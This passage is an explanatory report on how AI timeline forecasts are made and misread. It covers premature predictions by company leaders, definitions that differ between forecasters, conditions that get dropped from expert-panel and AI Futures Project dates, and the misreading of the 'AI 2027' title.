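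Company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025 that had failed by January 2026. Elon Musk predicted that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of all software code. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

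Forecasts made decades ahead have tended to put advances too late, while enthusiasts have tended to expect too much in the next year or two, particularly when predicting that AI would do whole jobs. Important exceptions include the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which few forecasters expected. This record is a reason to be cautious about predictions of AI-run companies in 2027, but only a weak reason to be confident that such companies are decades away.

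### Mixing up events and dropping conditions

Most of the 22-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2028 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 may come from their definitions, since "weakly general AI" is a much easier target than outdoing strong professionals in every office job. Forecasts can appear to conflict even within the same group. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave much later dates for AI automating all jobs than for AI doing all tasks better than people.

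People also redefine forecast events after the fact. Amodei's 90% forecast was about all software code. Anthropic now reports a figure above 90% for its own code, but citing that as a late success substitutes one company's code for all code.

The expert panel's 2050 forecast is especially often quoted without its condition. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The panel's figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), with the chance reaching 50% at a later date.

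The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Its members didn't agree on this condition until August 2026. Before then, their supporting documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some members assumed there would be none. Including the risk of a slowdown can change whether an event is more likely than not. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes it past 2027, the overall chance is 42%.

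The title *AI 2027* also misled people. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the chance that the event happens by the end of the most likely year can easily be below 50%.
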